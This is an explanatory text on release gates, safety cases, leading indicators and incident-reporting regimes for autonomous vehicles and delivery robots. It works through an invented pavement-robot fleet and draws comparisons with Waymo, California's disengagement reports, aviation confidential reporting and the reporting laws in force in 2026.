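Restricting the first release can limit the harm from flaws the developer has not found. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo does this. When Waymo approves new software, it sets the operating conditions the software may drive in, how quickly it spreads through the fleet, the maximum mileage, and how that mileage is divided between cities. The mileage cap limits expected harm, which is the rate of harm per mile multiplied by the miles driven. The division between cities matters because the same permitted range of rainfall can carry more uncertainty in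 one city than in another.

Each limit needs two written conditions, one for widening it and one for stopping or going back. For the example fleet, they might be:

| Limit at launch | Condition for widening it | Condition for stopping or going back |
|---|---|---|
| Place: 30 km/h streets in two districts | Staff have walked each new route, and robots have made 200 supervised crossings of each new type without help | A robot meets a road layout that is missing from the list |
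| Speed: 4 km/h | A fully loaded robot stops within 1.2 m from 6 km/h on wet cobbles | A robot touches a pedestrian |
| Weather: dry or light rain, above 3 °C | In 500 trials in heavier rain, the cameras detect test figures as often as in dry weather | Rain or temperature goes outside the tested range |
| Fleet size: 20 robots | The fleet passes the gate below | The fleet meets one of the gate's stopping conditions |

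A gate is a decision point with criteria that the developer has fixed in advance. This one governs the increase from 20 robots to 60. The first stage lasts 60 days, and each robot makes 20 road crossings and one unplanned stop a day. The developer may add robots only if all of these are true:

- The robots have made 24,000 road crossings with the same driving software.
- No robot has hit anyone or forced a vehicle to brake sharply or swerve.
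- No more than ten stops have blocked a crossing or dropped kerb for over two minutes.
- Fewer than 36 of the 1,200 unplanned stops were the only one of their kind, which puts the chance that the next stop will be of a new kind below 3%.
- In a rehearsed power cut, no more than five robots blocked a pavement or crossing for over two minutes.

All the robots park the same day if one of them injures someone, or if two vehicles have to brake sharply or swerve to avoid a robot within seven days. If only one vehicle has to do so, the robots avoid the crossing where it happened until engineers know the cause. Only the head of safety can restart the service.

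A fleet of 60 robots could pass this gate even if vehicles brake sharply at its crossings about once a week. By the rule of three, 24,000 crossings without a case put the upper bound at one case in 8,000, and 60 robots make 1,200 crossings a day. Over the next 60 days, the developer should be prepared for up to nine cases with 60 robots, or 30 if it released all 200 at once. This difference is the main reason to expand the fleet in steps.

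The gate will also stop some fleets that are fairly safe. If the true rate is one case in 24,000 crossings, a fleet has only a 37% chance of finishing the stage without a case. The developer therefore has to decide in advance what happens after a failure. A sensible rule is to find the cause, correct it and start counting again from zero. The correction should address the whole hazard, since Waymo's cars returned to the freeways after repairs in 2026 and then entered closed lanes again.

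### Setting out the argument for release

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It divides that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the fleet, one claim might be that a robot never starts to cross when a vehicle could reach it. This depends on three others: the routes use only 30 km/h streets, the cameras detect vehicles 60 m away, and no vehicle travels 60 m in the time a robot takes to cross. The evidence would be a survey of the routes, camera tests and a calculation. Writing this out reveals a gap in the evidence, because the calculation holds for a car at 40 km/h but not at 45 km/h. The developer therefore needs to measure how fast people drive on those streets.

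Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL. It covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, and requires a safety case for the product's whole life, including maintenance and updates. It lists many hazards and pitfalls, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It also calls for an independent assessment and for measurements that would show when a claim is no longer true. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, likewise recommends that developers keep revising the safety argument after release. UL 4600 does not set an acceptable level of risk or a required number of test miles.

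The University of York's guidance, by Hawkins and colleagues, gives more help with building the argument. It has eight stages, which developers repeat as they learn more:

1. Define what the system does by itself and where.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios.
3. Decide how the system should behave to stay safe in them.
4. Turn this into requirements for each part.
5. Justify the design.
6. Deal with failures that the design could introduce.
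7. Deal with operation outside the intended conditions.
8. Verify the result.

The guidance requires developers to justify separately their assumptions that the list of hazardous scenarios is good enough and that the operating conditions are described in enough detail. For example, the description for an office robot has to say what the doors are made of, because laser sensors can miss a translucent door. The seventh stage is useful for the fleet because a robot must recognise that it has left its operating conditions before it can respond. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts the approach for trains and applies it while the system is still a concept, so that a company can judge feasibility before investing heavily.

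York's guidance covers one system at a time, before release, so it would not prompt the fleet's developer to ask what happens when all 200 robots stop together. It also depends on someone else having defined "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues report that the UK Law Commission asked the public whether a driverless car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. None of these options won a majority.

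A well-structured safety case can still contain a bad argument. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) includes an argument about soundness alongside those about the product, the process, compliance and context. Critics cited in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) say that safety cases encourage confirmation bias and deal poorly with uncertainty. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long. Waymo tries to reduce confirmation bias by having one team write the safety case, other teams run the tests, and a separate internal reviewer check the result.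 All of them work for Waymo, so an outside assessor would be a stronger check.

### What waiting costs

Delaying release to make a technology safer can also lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in most of the futures they modelled, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over several decades.

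The cars save few of those lives at the start. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's pace in 2025, replaces driving that would kill about 1.2 people. If its cars are 10% safer, they prevent one death about every eight years. The large totals depend on the cars spreading across the country and improving as they spread. A delay at the start therefore leads to many more deaths only if it postpones this later growth. It may, because companies learn from real driving, but a serious early crash can also set back the technology. Cruise withdrew all its driverless cars after one crash in 2023 and lost its funding the following year.

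Deaths alone also can't establish that a new car has reached RAND's threshold, because it would take about 22 billion miles of driving to show with 95% confidence that the cars cause 10% fewer deaths than human drivers. Injuries are more common and would give an answer sooner, but a company that releases at an estimated 10% improvement could easily release a car that is worse than a human driver. Koopman and Widen's warning about managing risk only in total also applies, because a national average doesn't show who is harmed.

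RAND's argument is convincing against demanding near perfection, but much less convincing against a gate that delays a larger fleet by 60 days. Its strength also depends on what the machine replaces. If the example fleet replaces vans and mopeds, a delay may cause injuries, and the developer should estimate how many, but if it replaces people walking to the shop, a delay is mainly an inconvenience.

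Too much caution can also create hazards, because a robot that stops whenever it is uncertain will block pavements. Waymo's approval process accounts for this in one of its twelve criteria, which compares the rates of improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars with targets, and includes their estimated contribution to collisions.

### How gates fail

The simplest way for a gate to fail is for the developer to choose the criteria after seeing the data. Suppose the first stage ends with three cases of sharp braking in 24,000 crossings. A manager argues that one driver overreacted, another case involved a robot due for maintenance, and the third happened at a crossing the robots no longer use. Each argument might be reasonable, but together they turn a failure into a pass. To prevent this, someone who does not know the running total should classify each case on the day it happens, using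 a written definition.

Repeating a stage has a similar effect. A fleet with a true rate of one case in 8,000 crossings has a 5% chance of completing a stage without a case. If the developer changes nothing and runs the stage up to five times, the chance of passing at least once rises to 23%. All attempts should therefore count, unless engineers have corrected an identified cause.

Companies often have no firm criteria for release. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a vehicle is ready. Song and colleagues' interviewees combined requirements, test scores and mileage with engineering judgement, and reported no generally effective way to define "safe enough". Two described shortages of time and equipment, which can reduce testing or force teams to accept known limitations. The study shows how commercial pressure can undermine a release check without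 anyone openly overruling it. But it had only nine interviewees, seven of whom the researchers already knew or had worked with, so it cannot show how common this is.

Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, and its Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. This protects against inventing criteria after the evaluation. But Favarò and colleagues explain that the company weighs all twelve criteria together and gives none formal priority. Weighing them together can take account of evidence that a fixed threshold would miss, but it also makes a bad result easier to explain away. Waymo has not published the full set of targets, so outsiders cannot tell whether it relaxed any of them before a release.

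The fleet's developer could give the city a signed and dated copy of each stage's gate before that stage begins. If a criterion proves too strict, the developer can revise it for the next stage and record the reason, but the original still applies to the current stage. The city can then compare the versions, as an assessor would compare the fleet's alarm limits.

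## Detecting and reporting risks in operation

A fleet that has passed every release check can still have flaws that its tests were too short to reveal. How soon the developer recognises them after release depends on what it measures, how easily people can report a problem, and who has to act on the report. Crashes reveal flaws slowly because they are rare. The developer can learn sooner from events that injure nobody, if it decides beforehand which ones matter and how it will respond.

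### Indicators that test an assumption

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before anyone comes to harm. Kilometres driven without an injury are a poor one, because the figure keeps improving until the day of the injury. A better way to find indicators is to take each assumption in the hazard analysis and work out what the robots would record if it were false.

| Assumption about the example fleet | What to measure |
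|---|---|
| Images are at most half a second old when a robot starts to cross | Age of the newest image at every start |
| The data link rarely fails for many robots at once | Largest number of robots that lose it in the same minute |
| The assistants can keep up with requests | Longest wait in each hour |
| No vehicle reaches a crossing before the robot is clear of it | Time between the robot leaving the road and the next vehicle arriving |

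Robots can record only what they detect, so the developer also needs reports from people. For example, a remote assistant noticed the near miss with the walking frame. The assistants could have a button that saves the last minute of video with a short note. Tram drivers and wheelchair users will see things that no assistant does, so each robot could display a phone number and its own identification number in large print.

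Engineers sort near misses by kind, treating two events as the same kind if one repair would prevent both. If they sorted by damage instead, a robot cracking a shop's glass door would rank above one stopping centimetres from a man with a walking frame.

### One indicator for road crossings

The last indicator in the table is based on the time between a robot clearing the road and the next car arriving (all figures here are invented). The robots cross only streets with a 30 km/h limit, and a robot sets off when its cameras show no vehicle approaching within 60 m. It clears the road 5.3 seconds after the camera image it used for that decision. A car at 30 km/h takes 7.2 seconds to cover 60 m, so it should arrive at least 1.9 seconds after the robot has cleared the road. A shorter gap means that the car was speeding, the cameras missed it, or the robot was slow.

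The developer counts gaps of under one second, which allows for measurement errors and for drivers slightly over the limit. The 200 robots make 4,000 crossings a day and normally record about four short gaps a week. The developer now has to choose the weekly number that will trigger a restriction. If short gaps occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives these chances of an alarm in any one week:

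| Trigger | Normal rate | Rate doubles | Rate triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 short gaps | 5% | 55% | 91% |
| 10 short gaps | 0.8% | 28% | 76% |

A trigger of eight causes a false alarm about every 20 weeks, and a trigger of ten about every two and a half years. The restriction only sends robots around a few crossings for a few days, so the developer can use the more sensitive trigger of eight. The developer should also close any crossing with three short gaps in a week, whatever the total.

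The trigger detects changes in the number of short gaps, so it cannot show whether four a week are acceptable. Engineers still have to examine those four, or they will get used to them, as the shuttle engineers got used to damaged seals. The indicator can also miss cases where a driver brakes for the robot, because the vehicle then arrives later and the gap looks longer. The developer should therefore separately count vehicles that slow down sharply.

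Suppose nine short gaps occur in one week, six of them at two crossings where delivery vans park. The vans hid approaching cars until they were 45 m away. A car at 30 km/h covers that distance in 5.4 seconds, so it would arrive only 0.1 seconds after the robot had left the road. The cameras met their specification and the drivers obeyed the limit, but the software assumed that if no car was visible, none was within 60 m. Nobody had written that assumption down. The developer closes both crossings the same day.

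Engineers change the rule so that a robot must see 60 m of empty road in each direction before crossing. They replay the recordings of the six events to check that the robot would now have waited. These recordings cover only parked vans at two crossings, so the engineers also test the rule with a hedge, a bend, a bus at a stop, a cyclist behind the van, and the same van at dusk. Waymo's April 2026 measures for freeway closures failed in a variant of the situation they were meant to handle. Before reopening the crossings, the engineers also check that robots do not now wait so long that they block the kerb.

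### What disengagement reports reveal and hide

California has the longest public record of a safety signal that does not depend on crashes. For more than ten years, the state required companies testing driverless cars to report each disengagement, meaning each time the car left automated mode because the technology failed or the test driver needed to take over. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, classified the 14,778 reports from 2022 and 2023.

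| Category | Typical problem | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Misjudging where another road user will go | 18.7% | 30.5% |
| Planning | Choosing a poor path or failing to give way | 30.0% | 9.0% |
| System | Hardware or software trouble | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| Perception | Missing or misreading an object | 20.6% | 12.0% |
| Control | Braking or steering badly | 6.1% | 16.7% |
| Localisation | Wrong map or position | 10.9% | 5.7% |
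| Outside the system | Another driver's illegal manoeuvre, or a construction zone | 1.7% | 0.7% |

The share of planning problems fell from 30% to 9% in a year, but this is weak evidence that planning software improved. Apple alone filed 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023, so the totals largely reflect what one company tested and how it described the results. Companies also counted disengagements differently. Waymo used simulations to exclude cases where nothing bad would have happened without the driver's intervention. Test drivers initiated 86% of all disengagements, often out of caution, so a company could improve its figures by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening.

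The descriptions also give little detail. California supplied no standard categories, and companies reused the same phrases so often that only 4% of the reports had a distinct description. A company can know why its car failed and still file a description that would fit many other failures. Khan and colleagues therefore say their categories mostly describe which function fell short, not the root cause. An earlier study they summarise had to discard about 147,000 of nearly 160,000 disengagements because two companies had described every human takeover in the same words.

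In an analysis of the 2021 reports, also summarised by Khan and colleagues, 69% of failures came from performance limits or gaps in the specification and only 14% from faults. Causes that make up a small share of the reports can still pose a significant risk. Construction zones, which fall in the last row of the table, led to two of Waymo's recalls in 2026.

In April 2026, California adopted new rules that dropped these reports, which "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies must now report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles driven (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Officials can use the mileage to calculate rates per mile, and the hard-braking reports come close to a count of near misses.

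However, the definition of a system failure could leave valuable information unreported. It covers a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably and makes a test driver take over. If companies read "malfunction" narrowly, they will report the 14% and leave out much of the 69%.

### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a hill. All 92 people on board died. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

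The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to fill that gap. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends a report to the space agency NASA, which neither employs them nor enforces the rules. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for details, and they then remove all identifying information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does enforce the rules, promises not to use the reports against people. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, although this protection excludes accidents and crimes. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards and publishes the anonymous reports in a database.

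The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Because people choose whether to report, the number of reports cannot measure how often something happens. A rise in reports about one runway may be due to greater danger there or to a campaign encouraging people to report. The reports are more useful for learning that a problem exists and why a competent person made a mistake.

A version for robots would need a neutral body to receive the reports, money to pay analysts, and a legal promise that regulators and employers would not punish the reporter. The promise would have to differ from the FAA's, since a remote assistant usually has no licence to protect but could be fired.

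Anonymity is also harder to protect. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but the example fleet has only five assistants, so its managers could quickly work out who was on shift when a robot blocked a tram. To protect the people reporting, the system would have to collect reports from many companies, and analysts would have to withhold small details such as the street. Many near misses also have no human witness, so companies would need to share machine records that use common definitions. They may resist because competitors can learn from those records. Airlines raised this objection less often because they bought their aircraft from the same few makers.

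### Inviting outsiders to report flaws

Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher privately tells the developer about a flaw, the developer confirms it and works on a repair, and they publish together on an agreed date. Many researchers allow 90 days. If the developer does not answer, a coordinating body such as the CERT Coordination Center in the United States can step in, or the researcher can publish alone. The deadline matters because a developer without one can delay the repair. Ninety days is demanding, since more than half of the repairs in the Zero Day Initiative's records took longer.

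A bug bounty adds a payment for each valid report. In 2016 the US Department of Defense invited outsiders to attack some of its public websites for about a month. More than 250 people submitted reports, and 138 of the flaws they reported were valid and new. The programme cost about $150,000, half of which went to the finders. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) found that bounties accounted for about 28% of the vulnerabilities fixed in Google's Chrome browser over three years and 24% of those fixed in Firefox. The Chrome and Firefox programmes each cost about as much as employing one security engineer.

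These results are good value, but they come from browsers, which anyone can study at home. Someone studying a robot has to buy it first, may have to break a software lock to examine it, and risks a lawsuit like the one that delayed the paper on Volkswagen's immobiliser. Makers may also stop answering researchers, as Unitree did in 2025, or leave flaws unrepaired. In 2017, Cerrudo and Apa, of the security company IOActive, reported nearly 50 flaws in robots and robot software from several makers. That August, they published details of some that they said remained unrepaired.

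A bounty can also attract more reports than a small team can check. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a stream of worthless reports written with AI.

The fleet's developer could start without paying for reports, by publishing an address for them, promising a reply within three working days, and promising not to sue people who follow its rules. One rule should forbid experiments on robots in the street, where a successful attack could injure a passer-by. The developer would then have to lend researchers a robot in a closed yard, since they cannot buy one. It should add payments only once its engineers can repair flaws as fast as people report them.

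### What the law required in December 2026

Each reporting law covers a different kind of event, and none covers all the signals a developer of autonomous systems would want to see.

| Law | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| US General Order on crash reporting | Crashes that a named company hears about | Near misses, blocked roads and distance driven |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws that attackers have used, and severe security incidents | Flaws that nobody has used yet, and safety problems without a security cause |
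| UN Regulation 155 | Attacks on vehicles that a carmaker detects | Failures without an attacker |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Causes of the incidents that inspectors choose to investigate | Patterns among events too minor to investigate |

In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report crashes, and applies until April 2028 unless the agency changes it. A crash is a physical impact with a road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. It also counts as a crash if a driverless car brakes suddenly and makes another vehicle crash. Companies have five days to report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, an opened airbag or a towed vehicle. They can report less serious damage monthly.

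Nobody has to report an event to NHTSA if there was no impact. The agency can still investigate such events, but it has to learn of them some other way. Waymo therefore did not have to report its entries into closed freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026. NHTSA does find some patterns itself. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that the agency wrote to developers in July about driverless vehicles that had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. California's rules cover some events without an impact. Since 1 July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice for a driverless car's traffic violation, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech.

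The federal duty to report a crash starts when a company receives notice of it from any source, even an unverified news story, but the company does not have to look for crashes. Consumer Reports (2026) cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other from federal investigators after a month. The consumer group wants manufacturers to be required to identify crashes wherever they can receive data from their vehicles. This would also make comparisons between companies fairer, since a company with better data links currently reports more crashes.

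NHTSA does not collect mileage under the order, so its crash counts cannot be used to rank companies by safety. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the public files give the month of each crash but not the day, so an outsider could not use them to measure a nine-day delay like Waymo's in the spring. The order would probably not cover the example fleet, because it applies to companies that NHTSA has named and to vehicles made primarily for public roads.

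Since 11 September 2026, makers of connected products in the European Union have had to report a vulnerability once they have reliable evidence that an attacker has used it. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a repair becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same and the final report is due a month later. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* notes that the duty includes products already on sale and that makers must also inform affected users. The deadlines can run from a customer's complaint, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

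A flaw that only a friendly researcher has used does not trigger the reporting duty, so the 2015 Jeep demonstration would probably have fallen outside it even if the act covered cars, which have their own rules. The definition of an incident is broader and includes events that could harm a product's security. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that anyone will be able to report near misses voluntarily, but it left that function until after the September launch. A pavement robot sold in the EU would be covered, but a developer that keeps and operates all its robots might argue that it has never put a product on the market.

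**UN Regulation 155** governs the approval of new cars in the EU, Britain, Japan and other countries, but not the United States. A carmaker must monitor its vehicles for attacks after sale, respond to them, and report to the approval authority at least once a year on what it found and whether its defences still work. An annual report can reveal a slow trend but comes too late to help with an attack in progress. The public does not normally see these reports, and the regulation does not cover pavement robots.

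The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles. They can demand evidence. Their purpose is to find causes and reduce risk rather than assign blame, which makes it easier for witnesses to speak openly. But inspectors start after an incident, and a small team can examine only a few. The government planned to bring the full scheme into operation in the second half of 2027, so in December 2026 it was not yet a source of warnings.

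Incident databases can cover some of what these laws leave out. The AI Incident Database, which a group of volunteers and researchers opened in 2020, accepts reports from anyone and relies heavily on news articles. The fleet's developer could search it for failures in other companies' robots. It is much less useful for near misses, which rarely make the news.

### How much to publish

An injured person's lawyer can request a developer's near-miss records, so the developer's own lawyers may advise engineers to write less, which would delay the recognition of risks. The law can reduce this problem by protecting the analysis from use in court while leaving the facts available. In the United States, for example, nobody can use the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in a claim for damages, but an injured person can still seek the underlying records. A similar rule for near-miss analyses seems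 reasonable, provided that it never excuses a developer for failing to act on an analysis.

Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for withholding information. Under the US General Order, a company may ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and parts of the crash description. Outsiders need these details to tell whether a repair worked or a known problem has returned. Consumer Reports argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. This is convincing for what the vehicle did, which any passer-by could have filmed, but less so for how its software reached the decision.

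The danger that disclosure will help attackers depends on the flaw. Knowing that robots struggle with hedges is of little use to an attacker, but revealing which reflective sign stops a robot on a railway could get someone killed. European law allows for this difference by letting the national response team that receives a report delay passing it to other countries when sharing it would create a greater security risk. A developer can ask whether someone could use the information to cause harm before a repair is in place. If so, it should tell the regulator at once and the public after the repair, with a fixed latest date for telling the public so that a slow repair does not keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

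Most of the fleet's near misses would pass that test and could appear in a monthly report to the city. It should give the number of near misses of each kind, the number of crossings the robots made, and the exact dates of the first warning and first action, so that anyone can calculate the delay between them.
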